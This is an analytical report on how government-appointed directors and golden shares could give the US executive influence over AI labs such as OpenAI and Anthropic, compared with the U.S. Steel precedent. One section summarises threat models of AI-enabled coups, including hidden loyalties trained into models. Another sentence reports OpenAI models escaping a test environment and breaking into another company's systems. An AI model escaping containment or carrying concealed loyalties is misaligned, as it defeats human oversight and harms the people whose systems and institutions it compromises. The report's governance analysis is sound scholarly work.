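# Government-appointed directors as a channel for executive control over AI developers

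## What a government-appointed director is and what a board seat can do

A government-appointed director is a voting member of a company's board whom a public official or body has the right to name. Governments have held such rights in banks, oil companies and steelmakers, usually because the state owned part of the company. Some states instead hold a golden share, which carries vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to the state's investment. A 2026 US bill proposes public ownership of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

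A seat on an AI developer's board might give the executive (the president or head of government and the officials they direct) a way to influence what the developer trains, when it releases a model and who may use it. How much influence the seat gives depends on which decisions the board makes, what the law requires of directors and how many other directors vote.

### What a board decides

A board hires the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day, and can fire that person. Directors also set senior managers' pay, approve the budget and the issue of new shares, and vote on major decisions such as a merger or a sale. They leave detailed work to small committees, which typically cover the accounts, executive pay and the choice of new directors. Some AI labs have added a committee on safety.

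Private investors have long used board seats to protect their investments. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms insist on seats because a stake in a startup is risky. Investors who control a board can shape management, budgets and long-term strategy. A government that bought a stake in a lab and asked for a seat would be using the same method, possibly for quite different purposes.

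OpenAI's directors used the strongest of these powers on November 17, 2023, when they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who took no part in the meeting. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Fan and Nguyen recount that within days nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman was back as chief executive within a week, and most of the directors behind the firing lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out when staff and investors opposed them.

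### Whom a director serves

Every director of a US corporation has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its owners. Directors owe this duty to the company, not to whoever appointed them. A government-appointed director who voted to hold back a model only because the president wanted it would breach the duty of loyalty. The breach would be hard to prove. A director can usually find a business reason for a vote, and courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made on good information and without a personal conflict of interest.

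Both labs are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above Twitter's estimated worth that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. The same latitude would help a government's director, who could present an official's wish as a public benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", is broad enough to cover a great many requests.

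A board observer attends meetings and receives the board papers but has no vote. Observers generally owe the company no fiduciary duty in that role, only the duties they have accepted by contract, such as confidentiality. An observer seat might be enough for a government that wanted information more than control.

Companies also choose former officials as directors themselves. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House, sits on Anthropic's. They may have friends in government and sympathy for its aims, but no official appointed them or can remove them. Paul Christiano's case is closer to a government appointment, because the government employs Christiano, although it did not choose Christiano for the OpenAI post. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board in September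 2026, the new director was still a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Christiano promised to take no part there in any OpenAI matters or model evaluations.

### The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's equity after the restructuring of October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation controls the Group through special rights to appoint every Group director and replace any of them at any time.

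Buying shares would therefore not get a government a board seat. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to secure the state's consent to the restructuring. The memorandum requires the Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it creates any other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must notify the attorney general 21 days before it agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors. A public official could join the board only if the Foundation cooperated or a new law overrode the arrangement.

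Mostly the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in the first half of 2026, seven of whom also sat on the Group's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July. That makes nine voting directors at the Group. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board and are observers on the Group's. This is because Delaware's attorney general wanted at least two Foundation directors off the Group's board within a year, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025).

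Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026, divides the power to appoint its directors. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees. Through a special class of stock with no economic value, the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, which Stokel-Walker puts at four of seven. The founders hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

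The Trust grew into this position after starting with one director of five, under the original design set out in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), says the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The most recent addition was the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust.

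Neither company reserves a seat for a public official. At Anthropic, the simplest way for the government to get a director onto the board would be for the Trust or the founders to fill one of their own seats with someone the government had picked. That person would look like any other director to outsiders, who might find it hard to tell whether the government had a right to the seat or had only been given it as a favor.

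### What a seat could steer

A director's most visible power is the vote, but access to information is often more useful. Directors receive board papers and briefings, and they can question managers and expect answers. At a frontier AI lab, they could learn what an unreleased model can do, when the company plans to release it, and which governments are negotiating to buy it. The duty of loyalty limits what a director may pass on, but an official who appointed the director will probably expect to hear something.

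However, directors rely mainly on managers for information, and managers do not always have it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. The group could not establish whether the safety committee had heard of earlier failures, and it found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time board members, had its own staff. A government-appointed director might understand more than other directors if the company allowed the director to consult a government department's experts.

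A director's vote counts for more on a small committee than on the full board. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A third member would break any tie between them. OpenAI's rules could keep a government-appointed director off some committees. The Group's committees on audit, pay and nominations admit only independent directors, and its board judges whether a director has a relationship that could compromise that independence. The board might well decide that ties to a president are such a relationship.

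The director's remaining power is influence over the chief executive's job. Even without enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, a director may have this influence if the chief executive knows that the director would vote for dismissal and often speaks with the president.

What could the executive do with these powers? Its targets fall under development, deployment and access.

Development covers what a lab trains and how, including how much computing power goes to military or scientific work and which written principles engineers train a model to follow. Those principles shape the model's values and the political slant of its answers. Boards approve the budget but seldom vote on the principles, so a director who wanted a model to treat the ruling party more favorably would have to work through the chief executive or persuade the board to adopt a policy that sounded neutral.

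Deployment covers the timing of releases and the safety approval that comes before them, and it is where a board's formal powers affect the product most directly. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Ordinarily, though, OpenAI's chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe to release, after advice from an internal group. Pressure on that one person could therefore influence a release as much as a seat on the committee. Stokel-Walker found no equally clear account in Anthropic's prospectus of who makes this decision.

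As a safeguard, OpenAI's agreement with California requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors must disregard shareholders' profits or "any other interest", which plainly includes a president's electoral interest. But a delay before an election can look the same in the board's minutes as a delay for further testing, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

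Access covers whom the lab serves, whom it cuts off and who can see users' data. An executive might want the lab to cut off a rival's campaign or a critical newspaper, give the executive's own agencies a stronger model than anyone else gets, or hand over records of what people have asked a chatbot. A single director has no authority to order any of this, because directors act as a body and managers control the systems. The director could press for a contract that grants what the executive wants, or learn of a refusal early enough for officials to respond. Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely boards watch such contracts. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee had reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

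### The arithmetic of one seat in seven

Suppose a government names one director on a board of seven. That director's vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome, only when the other six split three to three. If those six vote independently and are each equally likely to vote either way, there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of votes, and 20 of them are three-to-three splits. The government's director is therefore pivotal about 31% of the time.

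A director's vote is somewhat more likely to decide the outcome in a smaller group. If the other members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that one director's vote is decisive is 27% (70 in 256) on a board of nine, like OpenAI Group's, and 50% on a committee of three.

Vacancies and tie-breaking rules also affect how often one director's vote decides the result. In early October 2026, one of Anthropic's seven seats was empty, and the chief executive broke ties under the company certificate then in force, as loops noted. A government-appointed director in one of the six filled seats would have decided the result only when the chief executive had exactly one ally among the other four directors. That happens in 8 of the 32 ways the other five directors, including the chief executive, could vote, or 25%.

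In practice, directors do not vote at random. Many trust the chief executive, who knows the business better than they do and may have recruited them. If the chief executive and three loyal directors always vote together, they hold four of the seven votes, and the government's director never casts the deciding vote. Now suppose instead that each of the other six directors fears losing contracts or being investigated, and so backs the government's side 70% of the time. They split evenly less often than if they voted at random, so the government's director casts the deciding vote less often, but the government's side wins far more often.

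| How the other six directors vote | Seat is pivotal | Government's side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each either way with equal chance | 31% | 66% |
| Chief executive and three allies as a bloc, either way with equal chance | 0% | 50% |
| Each for the government's side 70% of the time | 19% | 93% |

The last row is the most worrying, but the seat explains little of it. Frightened directors might vote the same way with no official in the room. A seat may still add pressure, because directors who could once have refused quietly would know that the official could report them. The coin-toss figure also covers only questions that reach a vote, and a chief executive who expects trouble can settle a matter beforehand or keep it off the agenda.

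### Why control of a lab might matter more than control of a steelmaker

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case for concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who has tried to seize power, or to hold it unlawfully, has needed soldiers to obey and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check, because a leader could replace the people who refused.

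The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A leader might openly deploy systems built to obey that leader alone. Someone inside a lab might train a hidden loyalty into models that the army and the civil service later adopt. Or a small group might keep the strongest capabilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design for itself. A compliant lab could bring about either of the last two, because it controls how its models are developed and who has access to them.

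The main reply is that the leader would still need many people. Engineers have to train the loyal system, operators have to run the data centers, and soldiers and officials remain necessary until machines can do their jobs, including the physical work. Several companies and countries also have advanced models, so the leader's opponents would have AI too. One director at one lab controls none of these people or models. The reply seems right about a single seat, and the OpenAI staff who forced Altman's return in 2023 are evidence that a lab's employees can reverse a board's decision.

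Its weak point is that it relies on the lab still needing those employees. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI systems improve their successors. As AI systems do more of that work, fewer engineers will be able to stop an order by refusing it, and more would depend on the chief executive and the board.

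## What the US executive asked of AI labs in 2025 and 2026 without a board seat

The US executive had no right to name a director at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, but it pressed AI labs hard through purchasing rules, export controls, a national security blacklist and simple requests. The outcomes of six notable demands roughly show what a board seat would add. If the government came to own part of a lab, as some have proposed, it would hold any board seat in addition to these powers.

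| Date | Demand | Tool | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Politically neutral models for federal agencies | Purchasing rules | Development | Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 2026 |
| February 2026 | Military use of Claude without Anthropic's limits | Contract terms, then a blacklist | Access | Anthropic refused, and courts split over the punishment |
| June 2, 2026 | Early government access to new models | Voluntary scheme under an executive order | Deployment and access | Officials have withheld details of the scheme |
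| June 12, 2026 | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Export controls | Deployment and access | Anthropic withdrew them until July 1 |
| 2026 | A smaller initial release of GPT-5.6 | Request | Deployment and access | OpenAI limited the release at first |
| December 2026 | A pause in cryptography research | Request | Development | The labs restricted access to their findings but announced no pause |

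### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only those large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that follow two principles. A model must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. The only "dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images.

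The demand concerns how models are developed, but the order covers only what the government buys, and it states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

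Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into detailed rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to obtain at least a model's usage policy, a summary of its training and risks, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies can also ask about content filters, tests for political bias and any changes a developer made to satisfy a foreign government. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the rules on to its purchasing staff in May.

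A lab could probably comply by handing over documents, without retraining a model. But there is no agreed measure of neutrality, and officials judge whether a model is neutral. A lab that did not want to maintain a separate version for the government might adjust the model for all its customers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions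 for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter a deployed model or shut it down.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the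 second that it was essential to it.

Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. About an hour later, Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. By then, Lawfare noted, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

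Hegseth issued the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. Congress had written them to address sabotage by adversaries, and no US company had ever received the label, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026). Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one for each law, and they had different outcomes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the bans on March 26. She wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the government's reasons were "pretextual" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and gone beyond what the law allowed.

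The government justified the designation solely with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael cited, among other things, Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might use Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

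The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

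Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, but the executive never got the contract term it wanted.

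### Early access, withdrawn models and a limited release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for labs to show the government their most capable models before release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on how useful a model would be in cyberattacks and defense.

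A lab that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to a first group of trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials also help choose those partners. The arrangement therefore concerns both deployment and access, even though the order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" system. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and warned that the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for stronger oversight.

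Only ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a compulsory tool, applying export controls (the rules on which goods and technology may go abroad) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the US now had a licensing system in practice. Outsiders know little about how it works, and in November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose material about it.

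These were the executive's clearest successes, largely because of their speed. The two models were unavailable for 19 days. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after filing its lawsuit, and the injunction took effect seven days later. At the same pace, a court order against the export controls would have taken effect only after the models were available again.

### The request to pause cryptography research

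The newest request concerned the labs' research. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. Digg summarized the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

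The companies replied on December 5 with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. They had limited who could see the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone devise new attacks, but announced no pause.

The request had an obvious public purpose, because criminals or foreign spies could exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. It could also serve the NSA's own interests, since an agency that intercepts communications might want to know about a weakness before others do. A government-appointed director who argued for the pause in a board meeting could cite the public purpose whether or not the NSA's interests were the real reason.

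### What one director could have done in the Pentagon dispute

We can only infer what part a government-named director would have played if one had already been on Anthropic's board when Hegseth set the deadline, although some of that inference rests on documented events. The court's account of the facts covers Amodei, Anthropic's policy chief Sarah Heck, and the officials they dealt with, but not the board's discussions.

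The best evidence concerns information. On February 27 Amodei sent employees a memo about the dispute and OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon. He called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" and wrote that the administration disfavored Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The Information published the memo on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation. Lin found no sign that the government had seen it earlier, but government lawyers later used it in court. A government-appointed director could have read the memo the day Amodei sent it and passed it to the Pentagon before Hegseth signed, though the duty of loyalty might have forbidden this.

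The director might also have learned the company's legal strategy. A board would normally hear about a plan to sue the federal government, including which courts the lawyers preferred and which of their own arguments they thought were weak. Under Delaware law, a company can withhold its lawyers' advice from a director once the director's interests clearly conflict with its own. Anthropic could probably have done so after the ultimatum. Withholding advice would have been harder to justify in the fall of 2025, when the two sides were still negotiating on good terms. During those negotiations, a director might have heard which restrictions Anthropic would give up.

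A government-appointed director could have made a respectable business case for accepting the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic's own lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the company might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Michael's email of March 4 suggests that the remaining gap between the two sides was small. An independent director might have made the same case, so the other directors would have struggled to tell whether their colleague was giving honest advice or carrying out instructions.

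The vote on Amodei's job would have mattered less. The director could have asked the board to discuss how Amodei had handled the dispute, which might have been uncomfortable, but would have needed three allies on the seven-member board to go further.

A director who reported back to the government might have eased the dispute. The government's case rested partly on a fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. In California, the company showed that it could not access a model once the military had it, which the government did not contradict. A trusted director could have told officials this in February. But the director could also have reported a careless remark about refusing military work, which would have strengthened the Pentagon's case.

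One director probably would not have persuaded Anthropic to drop the two limits. Amodei had staked the company's reputation on them, and Anthropic argued that giving them up would erode its founding purpose. But the director's reports might have changed how the government applied pressure. If officials had known that the board was more worried about losing defense contractors as customers than about losing the Pentagon, they could have threatened those sales first and held back their other threats.

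### Whether an executive with these powers needs a seat

On this record, it is unclear why a president would want a board seat, since one vote in seven seems weak compared with the influence the executive already has. The Commerce Department got two models withdrawn without winning any director's vote, and OpenAI cut back a release because officials asked. The president can also order contracts cancelled across the whole government in an afternoon, and the agencies obeyed within days, some within hours.

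However, courts can review these orders. The California case depended on officials' public written statements. Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans in angry social media posts, which Judge Lin used as evidence that they wanted to punish Anthropic. Officials at the Treasury and the housing finance agency had also posted announcements. If a director had applied the same pressure in a closed meeting, the record would have been cautiously worded minutes, which outsiders seldom see.

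A government-appointed director would also have left less to sue over. Anthropic could challenge an order from Hegseth but could hardly challenge a decision by its own board. A customer or employee who objected would have to show that the government was responsible for the decision. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because the government had created it and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. One director at a private lab falls far short of that. A plaintiff could still sue officials for coercing the board, but would need evidence of what they told the director.

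Court review protects a lab less than this might suggest. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep its blacklist, and in its April order described the harm as the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic also had the money to fight in two courts at once, whereas a smaller lab might have given in after the first phone call.

Outside pressure is not always visible either. The request about GPT-5.6 involved no published order, and the public learned of the NSA's request from a newspaper. A quiet request can be almost as confidential as a board meeting, but managers can discuss it among themselves before they answer. With a government-appointed director on the board, officials might learn how the company reached its answer, including who wanted to refuse and how firmly.

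Without a board seat, the executive got its way most clearly on deployment and access, where the government can forbid an export or stop buying. Its results on development were weaker. The neutrality rules apply only to federal purchases, and vendors can largely meet them with paperwork. The cryptography request has so far produced new restrictions but no announced pause. A director has a say in the whole company's budget and research plans, including those for products the government never buys. A seat could therefore help the executive most on development, although boards rarely vote on how engineers train a model.

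A president can hurt a lab or delay a model without a board seat. A seat would mainly provide information and a private way to apply pressure. Both would strengthen the president's existing powers, because officials can threaten a company more effectively when they know what it fears.

### Paul Christiano and OpenAI's safety committee

Paul Christiano, a government adviser, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He later evaluated frontier models for the government under two administrations. The foundation cited this experience in its announcement as a reason for choosing him.

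Christiano is an observer at OpenAI Group and has no vote there. His formal power comes from the Foundation, where he also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee can halt a release, so a place on it would probably be more useful than a seat on the full board to anyone who wanted to delay a model from inside.

Christiano's recusal from OpenAI matters and from model evaluations applies to his government job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It prevents OpenAI from gaining a friendly evaluator and Christiano from judging competitors' models. The recusal has mattered more since the June order because the center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order gave the institute and other agencies tasks with a 60-day deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs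 AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

The announcement contains no matching promise for his work at OpenAI. Christiano has not promised to recuse himself when the committee discusses a government request or the timing of a release that officials care about. The Commerce Department cannot remove him from OpenAI's board, but his superiors at the department could presumably make his government job difficult.

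Nothing suggests that anyone has tried to influence OpenAI through Christiano, who has a long record of independent work on AI risk. But his appointment shows that the safeguards restrict only his government work. If the executive asked OpenAI to hold back a model, Christiano would have to stay out of the matter at the Commerce Department, but he could still help decide OpenAI's answer.

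## The president's director at U.S. Steel

President Trump personally appointed a director of United States Steel Corporation (U.S. Steel) in November 2025, whereas no official chose Paul Christiano for OpenAI's board. Trump used a golden share that U.S. Steel had issued five months earlier, when a Japanese firm bought the company. The share also lets him block ten kinds of company decision. Judging by the record so far, the power to block has mattered much more than the board seat.

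### How the takeover came to include a golden share

Nippon Steel offered to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. Shareholders approved the sale by a wide margin, but the United Steelworkers union opposed it. So did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, in an election year when the company's home state, Pennsylvania, could decide the presidency.

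The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. It warned that Nippon Steel "faces a different set of commercial incentives" from U.S. Steel, according to the law firm Cravath. The agencies could not agree on a remedy and left the decision to Biden, who blocked the sale on January 3, 2025. His order reserved the president's right to issue further orders, and Trump relied on that right in April to start a new review. No president had reopened a review that a predecessor had closed, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*.

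Trump allowed the purchase on June 13, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028, and U.S. Steel issued the golden share. "We have a golden share, which I control," Trump said, as quoted by Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*

Britain introduced golden shares in the 1980s to protect newly privatized companies from foreign takeovers. Other European countries and Brazil adopted them, and China has its own version, the special management share. Golden shares became less common in Europe after the European Court of Justice ruled that several of them unjustifiably restricted the movement of capital. European governments mostly kept golden shares in companies they were selling, but the US government had never owned U.S. Steel and got its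 share in return for allowing the company's sale.

### The ten decisions that need consent

The national security agreement is confidential, but U.S. Steel filed its new charter, which sets out how the company is governed, with securities regulators. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the charter's consent clause, which the table below paraphrases.

| Clause | What the company may not do without consent | Limits and exceptions |
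|---|---|---|
| a | Change the charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| b | Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad | None |
| c | Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | Depends on the company getting permits quickly |
| d | Close, idle or sell a plant | Ends June 18, 2027, for Granite City and June 18, 2035, for other plants; excludes temporary idling and events beyond the company's control |
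| e | Depart from federal agencies' recommendations on trade actions | None |
| f | Make a material acquisition of a US business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| g | Sell steel on the spot market below 85% of a price index | Measured over six months |
| h | Take direct financial aid from Japan's government | Excludes loans on commercial terms and aid for research in Japan |
| i | Cut employees' base salaries | Ends June 18, 2030 |
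| j | Make material changes to its US sourcing of raw materials and steel | Excludes changes meant to benefit the company or its customers |

Anything the company does without the required consent is "null and void". The government can therefore block an action without a formal veto by not replying, and the clause sets no deadline for an answer. Clause (a) stops the company from deleting the other nine.

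Most of the clauses let the government stop a change but not order one. Clause (e) works much like an order, because the company needs consent to ignore a recommendation from the Treasury and Commerce departments to take a trade action, such as petitioning for tariffs on imported steel.

### Consent from Donald Trump by name

Under the charter, this consent must come in writing from Trump or a person he designates whenever "Donald J. Trump is serving as President". At any other time it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, so Trump's successors would have to act through them. This does not match the White House's statement, reported by Spotlight PA (2025), that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is".

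The difference might be small in practice. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer and former CFIUS official, told S&P Global (2025) that the agencies "ultimately report to the president." But a department usually has career staff and written procedures, and its officials might object to an improper request, while Trump can refuse consent without consulting them.

U.S. Steel's charter bars anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace the company's chief executive, from acting as Trump's designee. An AI lab could ask for a similar ban on officials with ties to a competitor.

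Techdirt reproduced text from the fifth restated version of U.S. Steel's charter, which the company filed in June 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. By November Trump was citing a sixth version, so some of the wording may have changed.

### An "independent" director from the Commerce Department

The golden share gives the government the right "to appoint and remove one independent director" (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The share pays no dividends, and the government cannot transfer it. The charter calls the government's appointee the Class G director, after the class of stock.

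Trump filled the seat on November 20, 2025, in a message that the Federal Register published as *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025). He chose David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator. He also designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the vetoes. Both men keep these roles while they are government employees, "unless I direct otherwise".

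Trump can therefore end Shapiro's term by writing to the company again or by having him dismissed from the Commerce Department. The letter lists no grounds that Trump would need to remove either man. Shapiro would also lose the seat if he left government for a private job.

The companies had announced an "independent" director, but Trump's letter does not use that word. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a director is independent if the board finds that the director has no material relationship with the company. Recent employees do not qualify, nor do people who have recently received more than $120,000 a year from the company, excluding directors' fees. The rules mainly concern independence from management, so a government lawyer who had never worked for U.S. Steel would probably qualify. The rules no longer apply to U.S. Steel, because its shares stopped trading on the exchange in June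 2025, as Newsio (2025) reported.

The charter's consent clause does not define independence either. In the security agreement, the word seems to mean independence from Nippon Steel. The agreement requires a Government Security Committee of three independent directors, who report to both the board and the US government. Nippon Steel appoints up to eight directors, two of whom must be independent US citizens, and CFIUS can object to its choices. Shapiro is independent in this sense because he has no obligations to Nippon Steel, but he is plainly not independent of Trump. A lab that agreed to an "independent" government-appointed director would need to specify independence from the executive branch.

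Shapiro has little voting power. U.S. Steel had seven directors in July 2025, before Trump filled the Class G seat, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025). Nippon Steel owns the company and appoints all the other directors, so its appointees can outvote him. The seat mainly gives him access to board papers and a chance to argue.

### The Granite City plant

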